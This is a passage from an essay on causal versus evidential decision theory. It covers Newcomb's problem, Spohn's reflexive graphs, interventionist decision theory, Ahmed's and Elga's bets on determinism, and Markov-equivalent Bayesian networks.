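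If you decide tonight, the decision node has arrows to both the scan and the drinking. You decide to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours, and at noon you drink without reconsidering. If you wait until noon to decide, your decision comes too late to affect the scan, so you won't drink and you won't get paid.

In Newcomb's problem, what causal decision theory recommends depends on what the prediction responds to. Eells, who devised the tickle defence, had already drawn a graph with a separate decision node. In his graph, a remote cause influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent who is aware of her own decision learns nothing further about the remote cause from her act, so Eells concludes that she should take both boxes. Spohn then makes what he calls a "shamefully simple suggestion": the decision itself might be the common cause of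 the prediction and the act.

| Graph | Cause of the act | Cause of the prediction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision graph | None shown | None shown | Both boxes |
| Eells's graph | The decision, which a remote cause influences | The remote cause | Both boxes |
| Spohn's graph | The decision | The decision | One box |

An agent using Spohn's graph compares the expected payoffs of deciding each way. If the predictor reads decisions with 99% reliability and the act always follows the decision, the expected payoff is $990,000 for deciding to take one box and $11,000 for deciding to take both. EDT gives the same figures, but this agent gets them by intervening on the decision, which is a cause of the prediction.

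The method also differs from EDT in the chewing gum problem. There the gene influences the decision to chew, but the decision does not affect the gene. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the gene, so the method recommends chewing, as ordinary CDT does. An agent who follows Spohn's method therefore takes one box and chews the gum.

Spohn makes the same contrast with cigarettes. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, you may as well smoke. But suppose, perversely, that the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Then you should not have the desire, and if you are rational, you won't have it and won't smoke.

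He insists that this is still CDT. Every arrow in the reflexive graph is an ordinary causal arrow that runs forward in time, and he gives weight to a correlation between an act and something it doesn't cause only when the agent's decision produces both. He also says that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, because Eells's theory two-boxes too and counts as a version of EDT.

### An arrow that points backwards

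The reflexive graph is supposed to describe the same choice as an ordinary decision graph. To convert it into one, Spohn removes the decision node and works out which arrows the remaining variables need.

His general rule for removing a variable C is to draw an arrow from A to B if A influenced B through C. If C was a common cause of A and B, they are still correlated but nothing in the graph explains why, so he draws an arrow from the earlier to the later. Such an arrow may reflect only a common cause that the modeller has left out, rather than a real influence.

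In Newcomb's problem the prediction comes before the act, so this rule produces an arrow from prediction to act. CDT's surgery then deletes every arrow into the act, which leaves the original two-boxing graph. Spohn avoids this by changing the rule for cases where the variable he removes is the agent's decision. In those cases the arrow runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened first, so he gets an arrow from act to prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a leftover of the decision's influence on both the act and the prediction.

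He defends the change by arguing that the timing of a side effect shouldn't matter. Suppose the brain scan happened after you drank the toxin. Under the ordinary rule, the graph would then have an arrow from drinking to the scan, and surgery would leave that arrow in place. The causal structure is the same whether the scan comes before or after the drinking, so we should treat the two cases the same way.

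A two-boxer could agree and treat both cases alike by deleting both arrows, since drinking doesn't influence the scan in either, so equal treatment alone doesn't favour Spohn. His case depends on placing the agent at the decision node, before the prediction is made. A reader who accepts that placement will take one box because of the reflexive graph, without needing the shadow arrow. Spohn says his whole argument depends entirely on the possibility that decisions have effects besides acts. That possibility is easy to accept, since people often read one another's intentions from faces and gestures.

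### Deciding before the boxes appear

The claim that the decision comes early enough to cause the prediction is harder to grant. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks you to decide before the scan, but in Newcomb's problem you usually learn the rules after the predictor has made her prediction. If you decide only then, your decision can't have caused it.

Spohn anticipates this objection and calls it the misleading part of the story. He replies that even if you start deliberating only in front of the boxes, you may already have been committed to one-boxing, simply by being rational, and deliberation only reveals the commitment. The predictor could have observed your consistent rationality and concluded that you would one-box. He compares this commitment with your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anybody asked you. He admits that this may be the weak part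 of his account of Newcomb's problem, but thinks it is the only one.

People do have unspoken commitments, but an agent who discovers one isn't choosing it. Suppose a predictor examines someone at 7 a.m. who has leaned towards two-boxing all her life, and predicts that she will two-box. At 8 she hears Spohn's argument and is persuaded to one-box. Her new decision comes too late to change the prediction, and if she acts on it she gets nothing. Something about her at 7 may have influenced both the prediction and, less directly, her decision at 8, but then Eells's graph describes her situation better than Spohn's.

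Spohn's formal definitions assume a more settled agent. In a reflexive graph, the agent sees each act as the result of exactly one decision. If she can imagine deciding again later, she has to say that she hasn't decided yet, because being decided includes refusing to reconsider. For someone who makes up her mind in this way before 7 a.m., the graph is correct and CDT one-boxes.

Many two-boxers would be happy with that result, because they already accept that binding oneself in advance is beneficial. A participant in *Decision Theories* observes that a CDT agent who hears about the experiment before the prediction will want to stop being a CDT agent until the experiment is over. The dispute is about the agent who has not bound herself before she arrives, and Spohn can apply his argument to her only by saying that she was bound without knowing it.

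### Whether choosing is intervening

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested another way to reach one-boxing in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). Their proposal keeps the standard graph, but makes the recommendation depend on what the agent thinks she is doing to it. Stern (2016) explains and builds on their proposal in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*.

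According to Meek and Glymour, causal and evidential decision theorists can share a single rule, to maximise expected utility given some event, but they differ over which event. Suppose we add an intervention variable to the standard graph, with a single arrow from it to the act. The act now has two independent causes, the agent's earlier state and the intervention. Learning that somebody has intervened to make the agent take one box therefore gives no evidence about her earlier state, and the box is as likely to be full as before.

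An agent who thinks of her choice as such an intervention, and who starts with even odds that the box holds the million, expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both, so she takes both. If she instead thinks of her choice as an effect of her earlier state, she expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both, so she takes one. She uses the same graph and the same rule in both cases. Meek and Glymour conclude that the dispute is about the causal processes at work when people choose, and that their analysis doesn't place them clearly on either side.

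Pearl thinks it is common sense that anyone with a genuine decision to make should regard herself as intervening. Christopher Hitchcock defends a more permissive view, which he calls causal decision *metatheory*. He recommends using causal models to make explicit both what one is assuming about the causal structure of a decision problem and which question one is asking about it. Stern endorses this and argues that an agent should regard herself as intervening in some situations but not in others, and that in some she should be unsure.

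Being even slightly unsure has large consequences in Newcomb's problem. Let c be the agent's probability that she is intervening, and suppose that her act tells her nothing about whether she is. One-boxing is $979,000 better if she isn't intervening and $1,000 worse if she is, so on a simple average its advantage is:

(1 − c) × $979,000 − c × $1,000

This is positive unless c is above roughly 99.9%, so someone who is 99.8% confident that her choices are interventions should still take one box. A causal decision theorist must be nearly certain that choices are interventions to recommend two-boxing by this route.

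Stern also found that treating choices as interventions doesn't always give causal decision theorists the answers they want. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, a post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, works through an example. A gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking is harmless, and the agent is sure of all this, but she doesn't know how high the chances are. On one hypothesis, there is a 90% chance that she will intervene to make herself smoke and a 90% chance that she will get cancer. On the other, both chances are 10%. The two events are independent on each hypothesis, and she thinks the hypotheses are equally likely.

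Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Now suppose that she conditions on intervening to smoke. That is nine times as likely on the high-chance hypothesis, whose probability rises from 50% to 90%. Her probability of cancer becomes:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

So she has a reason to abstain, even though she is certain that neither smoking nor her decision to smoke has any effect on cancer. The intervention removed the correlation with the gene, but her choice is still evidence about which hypothesis is true, and that is relevant to her health.

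To get rid of it, Stern proposes an *interventionist decision theory*, which adapts a formula of David Lewis's:

U(a) = Σ_K C(K) × V(do(a), K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis: a causal graph with a set of chances that satisfies the Markov condition. V(do(a), K) is the value of intervening to do a if K is true, and C(K) is the agent's probability for K before she takes her act into account. Because C(K) no longer shifts with the act, the smoker's probability of cancer stays at 50% whatever she does, so she can smoke.

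### Schwarz's doubts about interventions

Stern's formula recommends two-boxing only if the agent can treat her choice as an intervention, and Schwarz doubts that she can. In causal models, an intervention on an act is a cause of it that is independent of its other causes. Nothing guarantees that one exists. If the agent's earlier state completely determines her choice, and the predictor's occasional errors come only from reading that state imperfectly, then there is no independent influence on the act. Such an agent, who might be a robot, still has a decision to make.

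Even where an independent influence on the agent's action exists, it may be unsuitable for evaluating her decision. Random fluctuations in her muscles that sometimes make her take one box are interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them, and they don't depend on her beliefs or desires. If she evaluated one-boxing by conditioning on a muscle twitch, she would be evaluating something other than her decision.

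Schwarz at first thought that Stern's formula did not need interventions. One hypothesis could make it certain that box B is full, and another that it is empty. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on each hypothesis, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility even if the agent conditions on her act in the ordinary way. Lewis and Brian Skyrms handled the problem in roughly this way in the early 1980s.

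Schwarz withdraws this suggestion in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Causal models normally obey a *minimality condition*, which forbids any arrow that could be removed without violating the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be empty, its contents don't vary with the prediction, so the condition rules out the arrow from prediction to box. One could keep the arrow by using unusual conditional probabilities, but these would already contain causal assumptions. With orthodox models and a known success rate for the predictor, the agent seems to have only a single hypothesis on which the contents of the box are uncertain.

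Two-boxing then depends entirely on treating the choice as an intervention, which must be independent of whatever the predictor examined. But the agent is confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so her decision can hardly be an independent error term in the graph. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's theory will have her act on a correlation that her act does nothing to cause, and he is now more reserved about using causal models in decision theory at all.

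This gives one-boxers a causal theory that recommends one box, but the agent's reason for taking it is now the same as EDT's. She conditions on an ordinary act in the standard graph, which nobody has corrected. The chewing-gum problem also returns. If her choices are never interventions, her chewing is evidence that she has the gene, unless she can notice a craving that screens off the gene from her chewing. To justify both chewing the gum and taking one box, she needs an argument that her choice is independent of its background causes in the gum case but dependent on them in Newcomb's problem. Spohn gets both answers from one procedure, if the decision comes early enough.

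### Not knowing which chooser one is

The simulation argument from the 2012 discussion avoids these difficulties because it doesn't need an early commitment or a theory of intervention, and all the arrows in its graph are physical and point forward in time. The agent can have the right graph and still be unsure whether she is making the simulated choice or the real one.

At even odds, one-boxing had an expected advantage of $499,500. Even odds are far more than the argument requires. If p is the agent's probability of being the simulation, and she wants the real chooser to be rich, one-boxing is better whenever

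p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which holds for any p above 1/1,001. A suspicion of a tenth of a percent is about enough.

The person who proposed the argument in *Decision Theories* thought it made no difference how a predictor who is always right actually makes predictions. The post's author replied that a predictor might instead prove, from the agent's program, what the program will output. Then nobody is inside a simulation, and an agent who knew this would have no reason to think that she might be. The proposer's point still holds for an agent who does not know the method, since even a slight suspicion that she is in a simulation is enough.

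If the predictor sometimes errs, though, the proposer held that the right choice depends on how the errors arise. One predictor might rely on psychological tests from the agent's childhood, while another runs a perfect simulation of her and then adds random errors. Even if both were equally accurate, the proposer would take both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second. CDT agrees if the agent knows which predictor she faces, because only the second gives her a chance of being the simulation, whose choice affects what goes in the box.

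The argument's other condition is that the agent care about what the real chooser receives, and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible in the real world would meet it. But the post's author pointed out that the predictor can still restore two-boxing by simulating an agent with the same decision procedure and different goals. The real agent can then tell from her goals that she isn't the simulated one, so her choice no longer has a chance of filling the box. The argument also wouldn't help two CDT agents with unrelated goals cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither is simulating the other.

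## The view that the standard graph is right

Orthodox defenders of causal decision theory reject all of these repairs. They think the standard graph correctly has no arrow from the act to the prediction, and that the agent should take both boxes. They can also reply to the 2012 comment by saying that nobody defined the theory by a graph.

### Causal decision theory before graphs

Robert Stalnaker proposed causal expected utility in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. By 1981 there were four versions of causal decision theory, which Brad Armendt credits to Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel. Pearl's method of cutting arrows came more than a decade later.

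Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They call a statement of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen" a counterfactual. An act's value depends on how probable the agent finds these statements:

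U(a) = Σₛ P(if I were to do a, s would be the case) × V(a and s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, and V is the value of doing a in that state.

The formula needs a reading of "if" that rules out *backtracking*, which is reasoning from an act to the conditions that would have led to it. Schwarz, in *An argument against some causal decision theories*, imagines someone who likes walking only in dry weather and sees that it is raining heavily. If she backtracks, she might reason that it would have to be dry if she went for a walk, because she never walks in the rain. She would then go out and get wet. On the reading CDT needs, it would still be raining if she went for a walk.

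Lewis described such a reading, and Arif Ahmed explains it in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with an example in which Richard Nixon hasn't pressed the button on a washing machine. To work out what would have happened if he had, we imagine a world that matches ours until just before that moment. Then a "small miracle" occurs, perhaps one extra neuron firing in Nixon's brain, and he presses the button. The ordinary laws then hold again, and an hour later his clothes are clean. In Newcomb's problem, the miracle comes just before 8 a.m., after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, so its contents are the same whichever act we imagine.

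Lewis's own version of CDT uses *dependency hypotheses*. Each one is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. His formula, which Stern adapted, averages an act's value over these hypotheses, written K:

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) × V(a and K)

A student deciding whether to revise may give some probability to the hypothesis that she will pass only if she revises, and some to the hypothesis that she will pass either way. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that, whatever the agent does, box B is full, and that, whatever the agent does, it is empty. Two-boxing is better under both. As Williamson and Sandgren point out in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, using such hypotheses doesn't commit anyone to a particular analysis of causation.

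Skyrms gave a similar formula using hypotheses about objective chances. James Joyce later put CDT and EDT into a common form, in which an agent values an act by supposing that she performs it, but the two theories use different kinds of supposition. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already know, including that Hitler didn't use such weapons, we conclude that something must have prevented their use, whereas if we consider what would have happened, we conclude that he probably would have used them. CDT evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it.

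Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls finding this view too ecumenical. For the dispute about graphs, the similarities between the versions matter more. Each version evaluates an act by what depends on it, and none refers to a graph. A causal graph is one way to write down an agent's beliefs about what depends on the act.

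Critics of CDT agree. Yudkowsky and Soares use graphs throughout their paper on functional decision theory, but they concede in a footnote that their argument that CDT two-boxes relies on the graphs "only insofar as the graph says that the agent's action is causally independent" of the prediction. They add that any formalisation with the same independence relations, graphical or not, would give the same results. Yudkowsky also defines CDT without a graph in *Causal decision theories*. In his definition, the agent imagines the universe as it will be when she acts, changes only her physical act, and runs the laws of physics forwards.

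### Testing the definition

Like the chewing-gum problem, everyday decisions show that someone can follow CDT with a correct graph. The textbook's student is 90% confident of passing if she revises and 20% confident if she doesn't. With the textbook's utilities, the calculation is:

- Revise: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't revise: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

If nothing else links revising to passing, the correct graph has an arrow from revising to passing, and according to CDT, she should revise.

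A defender of the 2012 comment might reply that CDT's graphs are wrong only in Newcomb's problem. We can test this by changing the problem so that the choice does affect the past. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022) describes a seer whose prophecies are generally accurate and generally caused by the events they foretell. Suppose such a seer decides at 7 a.m. whether to fill box B because of what she sees the agent do at 8. The correct graph now has an arrow from the act to the prediction. CDT's surgery leaves this arrow in place, so intervening on the act changes the probability that the box is full. If the seer is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

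CDT therefore recommends taking one box, without any change to its rule. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same answer, because the box would probably be full if the agent took only that box.

She needn't even be sure that she can affect the past. Let r be her probability that the box's contents will match her choice, whatever it is, and suppose that otherwise they don't depend on it. One-boxing gains her $999,000 if they match and costs her $1,000 if they don't depend on it, so it is better when:

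r × $999,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000

In Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT recommends taking one box whenever the agent's credence that her choice determines the prediction is above 0.1%. A CDT agent takes both boxes in the ordinary version because she is almost certain that her choice doesn't affect the prediction. If someone persuaded her otherwise, she would take one box and still be following CDT.

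CDT counts only causal influence. A critic can say that some other kind of dependence, such as dependence on the output of a shared computation, should also count. CDT's account of rational choice would then be incomplete, which is a different objection from saying that it gets the causes wrong.

### Why two-boxers leave the arrow out

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes her prediction and fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Two-boxers think the correct graph therefore has no arrow from the choice to the prediction or the boxes' contents, and that given this graph, the agent should take both boxes.

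The textbook supports them by distinguishing what is best given all the facts from what is best given one's beliefs. A rescuer who can block either of two mine shafts, but doesn't know which one the miners are in, may have to choose an option she knows isn't the best given all the facts. An agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty. She already knows that the imaginary friend would signal "both", and if she follows EDT, she ignores that advice.

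EDT also gives her a reason to avoid information. Suppose the predictor, who is right 95% of the time in the textbook's version, offers to show her what is in the box. Once she had seen the contents, her choice would give her no further evidence about them, so she would take both boxes. But taking both boxes is evidence that the predictor expected it and left the box empty. So she expects about £51,000 if she looks and £950,000 if she doesn't, and would pay £500 to keep the box shut. A CDT agent wouldn't pay, because she would take both boxes either way.

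### If two-boxing is so clever

When one-boxers point out that they end up richer, the standard reply is still that the predictor rewards irrationality, though Spohn came to find this reply self-pitying.

The textbook defends the reply with an example of two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". A blonde person who presses "blonde" gets $1,000,000, and a dark-haired person who presses "dark" gets $1,000. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" leaves with $1,000,000, but that is no reason for a dark-haired person to press it, since she never had a chance of getting that much. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that she never had a chance of the million either. A one-boxer who finds a full box could have had $1,001,000 but chose $1,000,000.

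Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward people for following bad theories. For example, a predictor could pay people for following "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make the theory good. Newcomb's predictor, however, bases its payout only on what it predicts people will do, regardless of how they decide, so anyone can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box. They also object that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what the two-boxer has to prove.

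They are right about that, but their appeal to riches also supports a choice that many one-boxers would reject. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When the agent does see both boxes full, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the most common view of what is rational. Yet people who would take everything usually find box B empty, so the argument from riches favours leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and compare it with the case of a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once she is safe. Many people think that she should pay, even though by then she has nothing more to gain from it.

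Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT advises agents to bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction. They think a correct theory should endorse its own use, but CDT advises agents to stop following it in future problems of this kind. Joyce accepts that a rational agent can want to bind herself beforehand and still be right to take both boxes if she hasn't.

The riches are no evidence of a missing arrow, because the standard graph already predicts them. Both sides can use this graph to forecast who will win and still disagree about whether winning more often makes a choice rational.

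### Suzie's bet

Ahmed attacks CDT without a predictor. In his example, Suzie believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. She also believes that she is free to choose, and Billy offers her a choice of two bets on a proposition P. It states that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She raises her hand to accept one bet and lowers it to accept the other:

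| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects what the world was like in 10 million BC, so CDT uses the same probability p for P whether she raises or lowers her hand. It values raising her hand at 11p − 1 dollars and lowering it at 11p − 10 dollars, which makes raising it $9 better for every p. But she knows before she chooses that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a certain loss over a certain gain, and a bookmaker could repeat the bet and win $1 from her each time she followed CDT.

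One might object that two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible. Without them, Suzie wins $1 by lowering her hand and loses $1 by raising it, and CDT correctly recommends lowering it. Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist can't leave them out. Before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability. Since P concerns the distant past, under CDT she keeps the same probability when she supposes that she raises her hand, even though P would then have to be false.

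Suzie could avoid the loss by drawing an arrow in her causal graph from her hand to the distant past. On some theories of causation, an act causes whatever remains correlated with it when a free agent controls the act. Ahmed grants that on such a theory Suzie would lower her hand if she followed CDT, but every human action would then affect the distant past. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

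Ahmed says he tried the bet on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, and all of them preferred to lower their hands. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT must recommend this too. The poll was only informal, and Schwarz doesn't share the intuition. He thinks Ahmed's first, looser statement of the bet misleads people. On his view, a hypothesis that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand implies that she will lower it, so the hypothesis may not be outside her control.

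Giving up determinism doesn't help much either. Ahmed imagines laws under which some past condition Q is true in only 20% of cases where people raise their hands and 80% of cases where they lower them. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT recommends raising, because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, and those who lower them gain 20 cents.

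### Elga's dilemma

Ahmed also devised a bet on the laws of nature. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, adapts it and combines it with a bet similar to Suzie's. Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, gives the true laws. In the bet on the laws, the agent raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. Since she is more than 50% confident of D, it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

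Elga calls his other case "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, implies that the agent will now raise her hand. She badly wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers not to raise her hand, which is worth T. H corresponds to the million dollars, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. Keeping it down is better by T whether or not H is true, and she can't influence H, so CDT seems to recommend keeping it down.

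No theory that values an act by supposing it can give both answers from the same probabilities. Call the probabilities of the possible combinations as follows:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. To endorse D in the bet on the laws, she needs a better chance of being right with her hand up:

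a > d + f

To keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past, she needs:

M(a + b) < Md + T

This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b ≤ d, and therefore a ≤ d − b. Together with the inequality for the bet on the laws, this gives d + f < d − b, or b + f < 0, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. A follower of EDT avoids the contradiction by raising their hand in both cases, but a committed two-boxer can't.

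Elga has another proof that bears more directly on the missing arrows. Suppose the agent is 90% confident of D, and the probabilities of D and H must stay the same whichever act she supposes. If she supposes raising her hand, D can be true only if H is, so H must be at least 90% probable. If she supposes keeping it down, D can be true only if H is false, so H can be at most 10% probable. The same conflict arises at any confidence in D above 50%. So she can't treat both the past and the laws as independent of her act, even though she believes she influences neither.

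Schwarz (2014) describes the same difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*, and Elga lists him among those who would avoid it by letting agents consider impossible worlds. A causal decision theorist could also hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, or follow Joyce and deny that Newcomb on the past is the kind of decision to which dominance reasoning applies. Elga considers several such responses viable but is reluctant to choose any.

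### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions whether the agent has the same probabilities in both problems by the time she acts, since deliberation can change them. In one example, the agent can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go.

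Suppose the agent starts out 75% confident that she will stay and equally confident that the predictor expected this. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 to her, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On a model of deliberation that Skyrms developed, she leans further towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she ends up certain to stay.

Suppose the same agent faces a Newcomb problem with the same two acts. A predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going always leaves her $5 better off, so she ends up certain to go. Her final probabilities differ from those in the previous problem, although she started with the same ones. Fusco accepts Elga's proof that no single set of probabilities can justify both of his answers, but holds that an agent who starts with a single set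 can reach both. In the bet on the laws, leaning towards raising her hand makes H more probable, and in Newcomb on the past, leaning away from it makes H less probable.

Fusco adds up the payoffs for an agent who faces both of Elga's problems at once. Keeping her hand down then dominates only if T is larger than the prize for being right about the laws. Otherwise the combined problem isn't a Newcomb problem, and causal decision theorists aren't already committed to saying she should keep her hand down.

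The reply blocks Elga's argument from shared probabilities, but changing probabilities isn't enough to produce both answers. Suppose that the agent is 90% confident of D and almost certain that she will raise her hand to endorse it. She must then be about 90% confident of H or more. If she holds H fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, D is false whenever H is true. So denying D is at least as likely to be right as endorsing it. To prefer endorsing D, she has to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. In Newcomb on the past, she has to hold the past fixed and let the laws vary if M is large enough. Fusco thinks that her approach needn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the bet on the laws seems to require an answer.

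An agent who is confident of determinism still has no influence over the year 1900, but she can't follow the instruction to hold fixed everything she doesn't influence. In Newcomb's problem she can usually do without that instruction, because the money doesn't depend on whether the laws have exceptions. She can hold the contents of the box fixed and imagine a small miracle in her brain. She could even let the past differ in microscopic ways, as long as the predictor's evidence stayed the same. The prediction would still be independent of her act. But causal decision theorists have no agreed general rule for what to hold fixed, and Suzie needs one to decide which bet to take.

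## Whether dependence in a Bayesian network is causation

According to the 2012 comment, CDT and TDT do not differ for anyone who uses Bayesian networks and defines causality in a "technical Markovian way". Defenders of the standard graph say the contents of box B can correlate with the agent's act without depending causally on it. If the comment is right, these defenders rely on a loose idea of causality, and a precise one would remove that distinction. But "Markovian" could describe at least three kinds of model, and one of them leaves out information that CDT needs.

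### Three kinds of model

A *Bayesian network* only has to obey the Markov condition for a single probability distribution. A *causal Bayesian network* also has to represent the effects of interventions correctly. In the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use, an intervention can fix any set of variables from outside, so the network has to fit a further distribution for every possible intervention.

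A *structural model* uses equations with error terms, like the ones Yudkowsky wrote for the sealed envelopes. Pearl calls such a model *Markovian* if its graph has no cycles and its error terms are all independent. If some error terms are correlated, he calls the model *semi-Markovian* and still regards it as causal. So Pearl treats being Markovian as a property of some causal models, not as a definition of causality.

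The equations also determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose there is a lever beside a box, and someone flips a fair coin. In one model, the box is full if the coin lands heads, whatever the position of the lever. In another, it is full if the coin lands heads with the lever up or tails with the lever down. In both models, the box has a 50% chance of being full wherever the lever is set, so no experiment on the lever alone could distinguish the models. Now suppose a player puts the lever up and finds the box empty. If she had put the lever down, the box would still have been empty in the first model but full in the second.

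Some people who study causation do without this extra information. In *Comment on*, a response to the statistician Philip Dawid, Shpitser (2022) describes Dawid's approach as using graphs, interventions and decision nodes but no counterfactual quantities. The CDT formula doesn't need counterfactual quantities either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT needs only a model of associations, while CDT needs one that also covers interventions.

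Pearl's technical sense doesn't make CDT and TDT agree, as the standard graph of Newcomb's problem shows. Take the earlier example, in which half of all players have a one-boxing disposition and half a two-boxing one. In equations:

act = disposition

prediction = disposition, unless a 1% error reverses it

contents = full if the prediction is "one box", otherwise empty

The model has no cycles, and the predictor's errors are independent of whatever gave the players their dispositions, so it is Markovian. If someone sets the act from outside, the box is still full half the time, so two-boxing is $1,000 better. CDT therefore takes both boxes in a model that fully meets Pearl's definition. TDT takes one box, but only by using a graph with a node that this model doesn't contain.

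### Three graphs for the same games

The commenter may have meant only that causality is whatever a Bayesian network represents. The trouble with this is that several networks can represent the same facts. In the games just described, the four combinations of act and contents have these probabilities:

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

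A graph with an arrow from the act to the contents fits the table. So does one with the arrow reversed, and so does one in which the player's disposition influences both. Each gives the right probability that a player takes one box and the box is full:

- act → contents: P(one box) × P(full | one box) = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495
- contents → act: P(full) × P(one box | full) = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495
- act ← disposition → contents: 0.5 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.495

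The other three entries are also correct. But the graphs give different probabilities that the box would be full if somebody made a player take one box. With an arrow from act to contents, surgery keeps the factor P(full | one box), so the probability is 0.99. With the arrow reversed, surgery removes the factor for the act and leaves P(full), which is 0.5. The common-cause graph also gives 0.5, because the forced act has no bearing on the player's disposition.

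| Graph | Chance of a full box if made to take one | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| act → contents | 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| contents → act | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| act ← disposition → contents | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT conditions on the act, so its expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, whichever graph it uses. CDT recommends one box with the first graph in the table and both boxes with the other two. Observing more games with the same frequencies wouldn't help anyone choose between the graphs.

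Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. The two graphs with a single arrow between act and contents are equivalent because neither implies any independence. Recording each player's disposition still leaves equivalent graphs. The chain from act to disposition to contents, the reverse chain, and the graph with arrows from disposition to both act and contents are equivalent because each implies only that act and contents are independent given the disposition. But forcing the act changes the contents only in the chain that starts with the act.

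We can sometimes infer from observations which way an arrow points. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler are independent and that each can wet the pavement. The natural graph has an arrow from each to wetness. If each variable has two values, this graph needs six numbers: one for rain, one for the sprinkler and four for wetness, given each combination of the two. If we reverse both arrows, we also need an arrow between rain and the sprinkler, because when the pavement is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. The reversed graph therefore needs seven numbers.

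Commenters on a LessWrong post, *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal*, discuss how much such an extra number should count against a graph. The post's first network has two backwards arrows and a spurious one. One commenter explains that n data points typically let us estimate each parameter to a precision of about log(n) bits, so each additional parameter should count against the graph by about log(n) bits. A standard score for comparing networks rewards fit and applies this penalty. But in Newcomb's problem, act → contents and contents → act tie on this score, since both need three numbers.

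Most people rule out the arrow from act to contents because somebody filled the box an hour earlier. This is good evidence, but it comes from knowledge of how boxes get filled, not from the table of frequencies. If causality is only what the Markov condition captures, the arrow is neither right nor wrong. Under both CDT and TDT, the agent sets a variable, so neither theory gives a recommendation until someone adds facts about what setting it would do.

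### Christiano's equivalence

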